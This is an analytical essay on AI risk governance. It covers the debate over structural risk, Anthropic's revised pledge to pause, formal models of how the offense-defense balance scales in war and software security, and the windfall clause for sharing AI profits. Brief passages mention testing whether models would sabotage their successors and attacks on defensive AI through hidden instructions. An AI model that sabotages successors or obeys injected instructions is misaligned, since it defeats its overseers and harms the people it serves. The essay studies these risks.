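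The Uber crash counts as structural on only one of these readings. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, set out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They defined structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems that could not have been averted "simply by changing one person's behaviour", one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The crash was not structural by this definition, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account implies that the emergency brake would have prevented it. Their example works only as a claim about a whole class of decisions, in which other engineers under the same pressures would probably have taken similar risks.

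Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to the original division for a different reason. He thought most existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change. He argued that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, and that calling it misuse suggests a villain who wanted it to happen. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

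Several AI safety researchers defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful. Steven Byrnes wanted a term for disasters that the operators did not intend, because newcomers often assume that fears about AI are fears about villains.

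Byrnes wondered how much of this was a dispute about the connotations of a word, and much of it was. But Krueger's worry has practical consequences, because asking developers to take more care will achieve little if careful developers lose to careless ones, though it could achieve a lot if customers or courts punish carelessness.

Clarke later became more skeptical of sorting risks this way. In a reply below *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, he wrote that it "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". He argued that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and that it is unclear when a case is "mostly" one of them. The same discussion includes an alternative from law, which grades harm by what a person knew: intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence and true accident. This scale addresses Krueger's complaint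 about blame, since Uber's engineers would probably count as reckless or negligent. But it grades one person's state of mind, so it doesn't account for the pressure the engineers were under.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how to classify AI risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists earlier classifications with three, four and six headings. One has a single heading for systemic risks, while another separates the AI race from risks that arise inside organizations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and defines the last as risks from widespread deployment across society and the economy. That definition concerns the scale of use more than incentives, so it would cover mass job loss but probably not the Uber crash. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks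 by who or what is primarily responsible. Both works allow their categories to overlap.

Others have tried to develop structural risk into a subject of its own. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian 2024, revised 2025) uses research on complex systems to study effects that emerge as society rapidly integrates AI. Two papers from 2026 apply ideas from safety science to the organizations that build AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends designing systems so that hazards do not exist, which resembles making the slope less steep.

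*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, without negligence or malice. The argument rests partly on three historical technological disasters, which can show how drift happens but not how often organizations with the same habits avoid disaster.

Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the kind of remedy each needs into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They said these were "not a categorization", because many real cases mix them. They left structural risks out of scope because these often require new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily supply. The 2019 article likewise held that many risks need collective action. A company can therefore include structural risk in its safety plan but leave most of it for others to address.

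On balance, structure is more useful as a way of analyzing risks than as a type of risk. As with the hikers, the effect of changing one agent shrinks gradually as the number of others grows, so no natural line separates structural risks from the rest. The label is still convenient for problems that no single actor can solve, as long as nobody concludes from it that accidents and misuse have no structural causes.

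### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A decision by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how the three views can lead to different advice. Since 2023, Anthropic had presented its safety policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on February 24 dropped this pledge. Anthropic gave the structural reason that the overall risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

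The new policy ties delay to what competitors do. If Anthropic develops a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures and its own are worse. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security.

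These conditions follow the counterfactual test quite closely. A developer with a clear lead can lower the total risk by waiting, because nobody else is about to build the same thing. A developer that is less careful than all its competitors can also lower the risk by changing its behavior. Between these two situations, when several companies are close together and some are careless, Anthropic expects a pause to achieve little or even do harm, and the policy does not require one.

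The earlier pledge was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund (2026), GovAI researchers writing in their own names, found that a footnote in the policy from its second version onward allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They also pointed out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if others did not keep up, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

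Someone who thinks mainly about accidents would want Anthropic to keep the pledge. On this view, the danger is that the model acts in ways nobody intended, and a competitor's progress does not make Anthropic's model any safer. The remedy is to do technical work, such as monitoring models inside the company and testing whether they would sabotage their successors, and to delay until the results are good enough.

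From the misuse perspective, the main worry is that someone will steal the model or use it to make a biological weapon. The remedies are filters on dangerous requests, checks on users and strong security. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but moved protection against theft by the most capable states to its list of recommendations for the whole industry. An analyst of misuse might object to that change more than to the loss of the pledge. The remedies also have a limit, because an attacker Anthropic turns away may find a competitor's model with fewer protections.

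The structural remedy is a rule that binds every leading developer and a way to check compliance. Anthropic agrees in its written policy, which says that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is likely for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. Williams and Freund accepted that the collective action problem is real, but they thought Anthropic's advocacy for regulation fell short of what its own reasoning implied.

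But a structural analysis does not show that Anthropic was right to drop the pledge. The company wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so its argument rests on a prediction about how competitors would behave. A pause could also change the structure. Williams and Freund thought it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted others to act. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies since 2023, and some might now use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the revision more favorably, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred honesty about this to a commitment it would not keep.

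In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The July version of the policy still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The freedom to pause may matter if Anthropic's leaders become alarmed by one of their own models. It helps less with the collective action problem, because competitors deciding whether to slow down cannot count on Anthropic to do the same.

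## A model of attack and defense as investment grows

Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders matters for the cyber conflicts that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked the narrower question of which side gains if both invest more. For example, two neighboring countries might double their armies, or attackers and defenders might both acquire software that finds twice as many security flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that such increases often don't cancel out, and that growth tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later.

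This question matters for AI because AI can greatly increase the quantity of something both sides already have. Training another soldier takes months, while copying a program costs almost nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, a shorter article published that December, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued that changes in quantity are also easier to forecast than new kinds of weapon. A new weapon requires new tactics, which armies discover partly by trial and error. Before the First World War, for example, most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire had helped defenders. Adding more of an existing weapon may have more regular effects.

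### Defining the balance

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Older definitions often treated it as a fixed ratio. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a rival that spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A fixed ratio implies that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million, which need not be true. Suppose $1 million pays for a wall along half a border, and $2 million for a wall along all of it. An attacker can walk around the half wall, so the second million adds far more protection than the first.

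To allow for this, Garfinkel and Dafoe used a contest success function, a tool economists use to study conflict. It gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Here *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's, and *S* is a measure of success, such as the territory an army captures. Investment can mean money or capabilities, such as the number of tanks or the number of flaws a team can find.

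Garfinkel and Dafoe then defined the balance in two ways. *Success-from-a-ratio* is how well the attacker does when the defender invests *R* times as much:

*F*<sub>R</sub>(*D*) = *F*(*D*/*R*, *D*)

*Ratio-for-success* compares the defender's investment with the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success, *S*\*:

*R*<sub>S\*</sub>(*D*) = *D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*}

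A higher value on either measure means attacking is easier. Because both depend on *D*, the balance can change as investment grows, even if neither side gains a better weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe used the term "offensive-then-defensive scaling", or "OD-scaling", for cases where a measure rises with *D* at sufficiently low levels of investment and falls at sufficiently high ones.

### Gaps in a defended line

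The invasion model rests on these assumptions:

- The defender keeps its army near the border, so the attacker has to break through the line.
- The line has *N* points, which are alike in every respect.
- Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker needs more than *B* times the defender's force at a point to break through. A common rule of thumb puts *B* at three.
- At most *M* units can usefully fight at one point. Beyond that they get in each other's way and make a better target for artillery.
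- The attacker must destroy the whole force at a point to get through, and each side's losses grow in proportion to the other's initial force.
- No reinforcements arrive during a battle.
- The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, and both sides position their forces as well as they can, given this.

Under these assumptions, the defender's best choice is to spread its army evenly, with *D*/*N* at each point. The attacker does the opposite and packs as many points as possible with *M* units each. The force that gets through is then:

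E[*S*] = Σ max(0, *a*<sub>i</sub> − *B* × min(*M*, *D*/*N*))

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the attacking force at point *i* and the sum covers all *N* points.

Garfinkel and Dafoe plotted an example with ten points, a required ratio of two to one, and room for one unit at each point. If each army has one unit, the attacker sends its unit to one point, where the defender has a tenth of a unit. The attacker loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the attacker strikes two points and gets 0.6 through at each, or 1.2 in total. With four units each, the total drops back to 0.8. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point, enough to stop a full unit, so no attackers get through. Doubling both armies therefore helps the attacker if they start with one unit each, but helps the defender if they start with two.

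Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrated this with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies misled the German army about where they would land, so it had to spread out, but the Allies still struggled with congestion on one of the beaches. Germany might have held every plausible landing site if both sides had had much larger forces, and the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything if both forces had been much smaller. One battle cannot test the model, but there is better evidence from an older and much more detailed model of ground combat, with several dozen parameters, which predicts the same pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe also reported that the mechanism still works if reinforcements arrive and if losses follow a more realistic rule.

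### Flaws the attacker finds first

The same reasoning applies to software. A "zero day" is a security flaw that a program's developers and users do not know about. The attacker in this model is anyone looking for such flaws to exploit, and the defender is everyone with an interest in fixing them, taken together.

Garfinkel and Dafoe made three simplifying assumptions. The flaws one side finds are unrelated to the flaws the other side finds, no new flaws appear during the period, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none remain. The model also takes for granted that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it, that all flaws are worth the same, and that everything happens in a single round. With *N* flaws in total, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero days:

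E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender misses. If there are ten flaws and each side invests one unit, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days. This rises to 2.5 when each side invests five units, drops back to 0.9 at nine, and reaches zero at ten, when the defender has found every flaw.

Ratio-for-success follows the same pattern. Suppose the attacker wants to find one zero day on average. If the defender invests one unit, the attacker needs about 1.1 units, so the ratio is 0.9. If the defender invests five, the attacker needs only two, and the ratio is 2.5. If the defender invests nine, the attacker needs ten. If the defender invests more than nine, no amount of attacker effort is enough.

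A simplified example shows how slowly the attacker's position worsens. A program has ten flaws, each side finds each flaw independently with probability *p*, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The probability that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is *p*(1 − *p*), so the probability that the attacker has at least one unpatched flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))<sup>10</sup>.

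| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Unpatched flaws the attacker expects to hold | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% |

The chance is the same at 0.1, where the attacker finds very little, as at 0.9, where the defender misses very little. Growth in investment begins to help the defender once each side finds more than half the flaws, but a defender who finds nine out of ten is still more likely than not to miss a flaw that the attacker finds. If a single flaw is enough to do serious damage, the defender needs to find almost every flaw.

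### Testing the assumptions

The number of flaws matters a great deal. If the program in the illustration had 1,000 flaws instead of ten, the attacker would almost certainly hold at least one even at *p* = 0.99. The defender needs the number of flaws to be finite and must also be able to find nearly all of them.

Software also keeps changing. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, pointed out that new features, new staff and even security fixes can introduce new weaknesses. AI may add to this problem if it helps people produce more, and more complicated, software. Garfinkel and Dafoe allowed for this, writing that defenders would have to find flaws faster than new ones appear.

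*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws and attackers that change over time. In one version, attacker activity must grow more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they effectively patch them. In a numerical example, AI speeds up the whole process, including patching, but discovery becomes the bottleneck and the number of exploits grows without limit. The defender may end up worse off even if attack, discovery and patching all accelerate.

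The original model assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. Suppose instead that the defender fixes only a fraction *q* of them in time. The attacker can then use a given flaw with probability *p*(1 − *qp*). With ten flaws, *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.9, the chance that the attacker can use at least one is 68 percent, compared with 9 percent in the original model. The probability for each flaw peaks at *p* = 1/(2*q*), so if the defender fixes no more than half of the flaws it finds in time, there is no later phase in which better discovery on both sides helps the defender.

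Defenders may also fail to keep up with attackers' investment. In the illustration, if the attacker's chance of finding each flaw rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the defender's stays at 0.1, the attacker expects to hold 8.1 flaws instead of 0.9. Murphy and Stone thought many ordinary firms were in this situation, because they run old software, employ few security staff and tend to spend more only after an attack. They argued that this had been a fairly reasonable risk to take, because skilled attackers were scarce and mostly had better targets. AI increases the risk by lowering the cost of each attack.

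But an attacker also has to decide whether searching is worth the effort. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender commits to an investment first and the attacker responds. If the defender finds flaws at rate *m* and repairs them at rate *μ*, the attacker gives up once *mμ* reaches a threshold *θ* = *vr*/*c*, where *v* is the value of holding an open flaw, *r* is the attacker's search speed and *c* is the cost of searching. Below the threshold, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*). The chance of compromise is 50 percent when *mμ* is a quarter of *θ*, and 10 percent when *mμ* is 81 percent of *θ*.

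This is more encouraging for defenders than the original model, because they can win without finding everything. But if AI halves the attacker's costs, the threshold doubles, and the defender has to double its rate of discovery or repair to keep the same odds.

The assumption that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated is probably too pessimistic. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, and the attacker gains nothing from a flaw the defender has already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-run effect of automated discovery ambiguous because the larger number of flaws found would help attackers at first, but the greater overlap between the two sides' discoveries would help defenders.

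### Where more investment may never help the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe identified four conditions that together guarantee OD-scaling, although it could also occur without them. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to stop nearly any attack there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. At some lower level of investment, there must be gaps that the attacker can exploit. Finally, overall success must depend on success at individual points, so that an attack that fails at every point achieves almost nothing.

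Missile defense probably can't achieve full coverage. Suppose an interceptor destroys its target with probability *P*, a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship with probability *Q*, and the defender divides *D* interceptors evenly among *A* incoming missiles. The expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)<sup>D/A</sup>. If *P* is 0.8 and *Q* is 0.5, the expected number of hits rises from one when both sides fire ten missiles to ten when both fire a hundred. In theory, enough interceptors could form a wall around the ship, but they would get in each other's way and destroy one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected more missiles on both sides to keep favoring the attacker.

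Garfinkel and Dafoe were more hopeful about swarms of defensive drones, which could hover around a target, coordinate closely and deal with several attackers in turn. Enough of them might fill the surrounding airspace. But they thought it was far from certain that growth would eventually favor the defender. Drones that fire at a ship from different directions might also face guns instead of other drones, and then the number of drones on each side would be a less useful guide to the outcome.

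Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but their conditions suggest why biology may be a harder case than software. A developer who finds a flaw in a program can often send every user a fix, but after a scientist discovers that a pathogen is dangerous, someone still has to develop a vaccine, test it, make it and persuade people to take it. Full coverage would also require protection against a huge number of possible pathogens, and a contagious one can spread far beyond the place where it first gets through.

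Biology may not always favor the attacker. Some defenses, such as cleaner indoor air, work against many airborne pathogens at once, and investing in them could make broad coverage more realistic. But defenders have no obvious equivalent of fixing the last few bugs in software, so it is risky to assume that enough investment on both sides will eventually make people safe.

Deceptive messages pose a similar difficulty. An employee who ignores one fraudulent email may believe the next, and a new employee may believe either. Training can reduce the risk, but it doesn't permanently remove a weakness the way a good software patch does.

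### When a stronger offense leaves states better off

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that the balance between offense and defense has a U-shaped effect on states' welfare. States do best when defense is very strong, worst when neither side has much of an advantage, and somewhat better again when offense is very strong. Most theorists of war, by contrast, would expect investment that shifts the balance toward attackers to threaten peace, since even a state that only wants to be safe may then strike first.

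The model has two identical states, which choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. Arms are useful only for winning or deterring a war. The loser of a war disappears and receives nothing afterward. The winner takes over the loser's resources and no longer needs an army. A state's welfare is the value of everything it can expect to receive, with later benefits counting for less than earlier ones.

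When defense is very strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack, and both states can use most of their resources for other things. Welfare falls along this side of the U as attacking becomes easier. Each state needs a larger army to stay safe, which leaves less for everything else, and eventually war becomes the only equilibrium, meaning neither state could do better by choosing peace on its own.

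When offense already has the advantage and war occurs anyway, a further shift toward offense improves welfare for two reasons. Striking first matters more and the size of the army matters less, so states spend less on arms. Wars also end sooner. Bressler and colleagues represented a war as a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(*m* + 1), where *m* measures the attacker's advantage and equals 1 when neither side has one. The expected number of operations is therefore (*m* + 1)/*m*, or 11 if the defender has a ten-to-one advantage, 2 if neither side has one, and 1.1 if the attacker has a ten-to-one advantage.

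They compared two of Napoleon's campaigns to show the difference. In 1805 he marched on Austria with 210,000 men, across rich farmland that could feed his army, and occupied Vienna in just over two months. Russia was poorer and much larger, which favored the defender. Napoleon spent half of 1812 assembling 685,000 men for the invasion, and lost most of them to death, desertion or capture.

The result depends on victory being better than peace. If even certain victory would be worse, neither state attacks, no matter how strong offense becomes. Bressler and colleagues called this the "Pyrrhic victory condition" and thought that nuclear weapons may mean it holds for many countries today. Their model leaves out accidental nuclear war, harm to other countries, and the danger that a bad government becomes harder to remove after it has conquered its rivals. Leaders have also often expected a quick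 victory and got a long war, as Germany's did when they invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

The October 2024 version was still a preprint and had not been peer reviewed. The argument gives good reason to doubt that every shift toward offense makes states worse off, but much of the gain comes from one state eliminating the other, so it is a poor reason to welcome such a shift. It also applies poorly to cyber conflict, where the victim usually survives a successful attack and both sides have to keep spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe avoided drawing conclusions about war and peace from OD-scaling, partly because theorists disagreed about what a shift toward offense would do.

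### Cybersecurity in 2025 and 2026

In the software model, which side gains from more investment depends on what share of the flaws each side has already found. One way to estimate that share is to measure how often the two sides find the same flaw. If their efforts are equal and their discoveries are unrelated, this overlap equals the share of all flaws that each has found. More investment helps the attacker if the overlap is below half and the defender if it is above half.

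When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote, the evidence pointed to a low overlap. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to know about a flaw a defender had found. A 2017 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, supported him, though Garfinkel and Dafoe did not consider it conclusive. On that evidence, better tools for finding flaws would have helped attackers first.

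AI has since made it cheaper to find flaws. According to Murphy and Stone, Google used AI to find a bug that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and fixed it before release. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the most valuable flaws used to be expensive specialist products that governments and brokers bought for use in attacks, but that language models now make finding flaws cheaper for defenders responsible for large amounts of code. This is the kind of growth in quantity that Garfinkel and Dafoe had in mind.

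But the same paper found that the bottleneck has moved to handling the reports. Someone still has to check each one, decide how urgent it is, write a fix and release it. The problem is especially bad in open-source projects, whose maintainers do not gain staff or money when the number of reports rises. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes AI systems that write plausible but false reports in seconds, while experts need hours or days to review them. In terms of the illustration, the share of flaws that defenders find may rise while the share they fix in time falls.

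The paper on ethics predicts that defensive AI could restore the balance in the long run. This would fit OD-scaling, but it is only a prediction, and defensive AI systems can themselves be attacked, for example through instructions hidden in the material they read.

Many organizations are also slow to install fixes that already exist. Murphy and Stone cited a British government finding that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The figure measures policies rather than practice, but it suggests that many businesses stay exposed long after a developer releases a fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out this exposure because it counts only zero days, and a flaw stops being a zero day once the developer knows about it. Even if attackers ran out of zero days, they could still exploit known flaws in the many systems that haven't been updated.

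The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models carry out cyber tasks. A higher score means that anyone with access to the model can do more, whether they want to attack a system or protect it. The scores don't measure what share of flaws defenders have already found or how fast they repair them. The tests can therefore show how quickly investment is, in effect, growing, but not whether it has passed the peak.

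Greater ability also does not necessarily lead to a matching rise in successful attacks. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that some attackers hold back because they fear retaliation, and automation would not change that. Conversely, a large number of breaches does not prove that offense has the advantage. Harvard's Belfer Center has noted that the widespread belief that cyber offense is superior is not based on any measurement of the balance.

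The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show which part of the curve cybersecurity is on, and there is probably more than one curve. A large technology company that uses AI to find and fix flaws in its own code before release may already be on the defensive side for some products. A small firm with old software and no security team is more likely to be on the offensive side, or to have a curve that never turns down because the firm fixes too few flaws in time. Faster repair would probably help such firms more than another tool for finding flaws.

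## The windfall clause, a promise to share AI profits

The windfall clause is a contract that commits an AI firm to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large, and little or nothing if they don't. It builds on an idea that Dafoe also raised in the 2018 agenda, that people may agree more easily to share wealth before they know who will have it. O'Keefe and colleagues, who worked out the proposal in 2020, focused mainly on annual profits above 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. They found no firm in history that had earned that much.

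"The Windfall Clause" warns of a future in which AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, and a few firms own most of the AI. It describes this future as unlikely but worth preparing for, and its authors write that they are "not very confident" that anyone ought to adopt the clause. OpenAI, which employed O'Keefe by the time the report came out, was among its funders. The funding is relevant because AI firms might well prefer voluntary giving to a tax, although the report also supports taxation.

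### From Bostrom's book to a contract

The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", which O'Keefe summarized in a 2019 talk as the view that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Bostrom suggested that a company could act on it by promising to divide any profits above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, equally among everyone on Earth.

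Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did little with it for several years, because they didn't know whether a company's directors could legally promise to give away money that would otherwise go to shareholders. O'Keefe took up the legal question as an intern in the summer of 2018. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe*, he said the question had turned out not to be "a particularly hard case".

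The main reason to sign early is that the promise has a low expected cost while a windfall is still unlikely. A firm that waits may also become rich enough to defeat any attempt to tax it. In the interview, O'Keefe added the moral argument that people who did not know whether they would be born in a rich or poor country would probably want the gains from a new technology spread more widely than the gains from industrialization were.

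The contract is between a firm, called the signatory, and a distributor, an organization that receives the money and spends it for the public good. A university or a state could in principle sign too, but O'Keefe and colleagues concentrated on private companies because these companies were the leading developers and had duties to shareholders. The distributor matters even if no windfall ever occurs, because someone must have the right to sue if the firm breaks its promise.

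### What a firm would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues gave an illustrative schedule that works like income tax brackets. The table adds dollar amounts, assuming annual world output of about $120 trillion, roughly its current level.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Annual profit in dollars | Share owed of the profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
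| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A firm that made $3 trillion in profit in a year, or 2.5 percent of world output, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 percent of the next $1.08 trillion, and 20 percent of the remaining $1.8 trillion. The total would be $10.8 billion + $360 billion = $370.8 billion, or about 12 percent of its profit.

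Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so a firm never ends up with less by earning more. The brackets are tied to world output, so a profit has to be large relative to the economy of its time. The schedule applies to all of a firm's profit, so nobody has to decide how much of it came from AI. In a conference version of the proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues defined a windfall more loosely, as profit that a firm could not earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. A court would find that definition much harder to apply than a percentage of world output.

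The 1 percent rate would raise little money. But small early payments would give the distributor practice in spending before the sums became enormous, and would make it harder for the firm to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

An annual payment of $370.8 billion, shared equally among about 8.2 billion people, would come to only $45 each. Even a firm that earned a tenth of world output would owe only about $265 per person. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped the clause could act as a kind of "unemployability insurance" for people whose work AI had made worthless. On this schedule, it could do that only for a small share of the world's population, or if several firms had windfalls at once.

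### Has any firm passed the lowest threshold?

When O'Keefe and colleagues compared profits for 2018, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had earned more than 0.1 percent of world output. Apple had earned about 0.06 percent. The largest technology companies have since caught up, though the year they did so depends on how one measures profit.

The report defines profit as income before income tax. Alphabet earned about $120 billion before tax in 2024 and $100 billion after tax. World output that year was about $111 trillion, which puts the threshold at $111 billion, so only Alphabet's pre-tax profit exceeded it. In 2025 both figures did.

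Revenue is a poor guide to whether a company has reached the clause's profit threshold. The chipmaker Nvidia's revenue of about $130 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 was above the threshold, but its profit before tax, about $84 billion, was below it. Its profit passed the threshold the following year. A high valuation doesn't count either. The Economist's *How to share AI riches* (2026) reported that a funding round had valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion, but that figure reflects what investors expect the company to earn.

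If Alphabet had signed the illustrative clause, it would have owed 1 percent of about $9 billion for 2024, or $90 million, which is trivial for a company of its size. No AI or chip firm has come close to earning profits equal to 1 percent of world output, the level at which the clause's substantial obligations begin.

### May directors promise the money?

O'Keefe and colleagues focused on Delaware law, because many large American companies are incorporated there. Directors must act in the company's interests, but courts rarely second-guess how they do so. Under the business judgment rule, a court can accept a donation that brings the company only an uncertain or intangible benefit, such as goodwill. O'Keefe said in a talk that shareholders had challenged corporate giving in seven cases and lost every time.

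Delaware courts also require gifts to be reasonable in size. As a guide, they use the federal limit on a company's charitable deductions, which was 10 percent of taxable income when the report came out. In the one Delaware case on this point, the court approved a gift to a museum without deciding whether it was 7 percent or more than 15 percent of the company's net income.

The hypothetical firm with a $3 trillion profit would exceed the 10 percent guide. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compared it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, shortly after the company was valued at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company, but the options were worth far less when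 Facebook granted them.

To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it succeeded, it would owe about $488 billion a year forever. They reduced the value of each payment by 10 percent for every year of delay and calculated an expected cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars. This was about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

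They applied a 10 percent discount rate by multiplying by 0.9 for each year, but the usual method is to divide by 1.1. Dividing raises the expected cost to about $1.1 billion. A very large company could still afford that, so the correction does not refute their argument.

The assumptions about timing and probability matter much more. If the same firm had a 10 percent chance of starting these payments in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207 billion, and directors would find it far harder to justify the promise as a way to buy goodwill. The legal argument is therefore weakest for the firms most likely to have a windfall soon, whose signatures would matter most.

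If the directors sign in time, shareholders would probably have only three years to challenge the decision. A court would also hesitate to cancel payments later, because the distributor would be an innocent party with a contractual right to the money. O'Keefe and colleagues looked more briefly at China, where company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", but none of them was an expert in Chinese law.

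### Why a firm might sign

A company might sign to win over customers, employees and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cited a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. AI researchers are expensive, so even a small part of that effect would be valuable. But other differences between the firms may explain the gap, and a researcher may not accept lower pay in return for a promise that will probably never cost the firm anything.

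The political motive is more convincing. If AI made a few shareholders very rich while many people lost their jobs, governments might tax the firm heavily or seize it. A firm that had promised to share its profits worldwide would have more defenders. A mining company in the Belgian Congo had a similar worry after it made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

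O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that the clause is no substitute for taxation, but they also told firms that signing it might protect them from excessive taxes. If it did, the public could end up with less than it would have received without the clause.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, considered whether the clause could also make a race to build AI less dangerous. A developer has less reason to cut corners if the winner keeps less. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 10, and caution lowers a developer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Caution lowers its expected payoff by 0.1 × 90 = 9. If the clause takes 20 from the winner, the reduction is only 0.1 × 70 = 7. Bova and colleagues modeled how to design a clause that firms would want to join and would trust one another to honor. The effect depends on that trust,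 because a firm that expects to escape payment is still competing for the full prize.

### Escaping the promise

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that anyone could write a contract strong enough to hold a firm to the clause. In a 2020 critique that O'Keefe later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined a firm with annual profits of $11 trillion and said it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for one year. The people drafting it today might have $10 million, so the firm could outspend them a million to one. The most lopsided case he described was a libel suit in which McDonald's spent several million dollars against two people who spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

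Leike said he made up his numbers, and they are too high for the illustrative schedule. A firm with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion at today's world output, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. A commenter also pointed out that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping. Even so, $2 trillion would pay for an enormous search for loopholes, and Leike noted that large internet companies already avoid most of their taxes with far less at stake.

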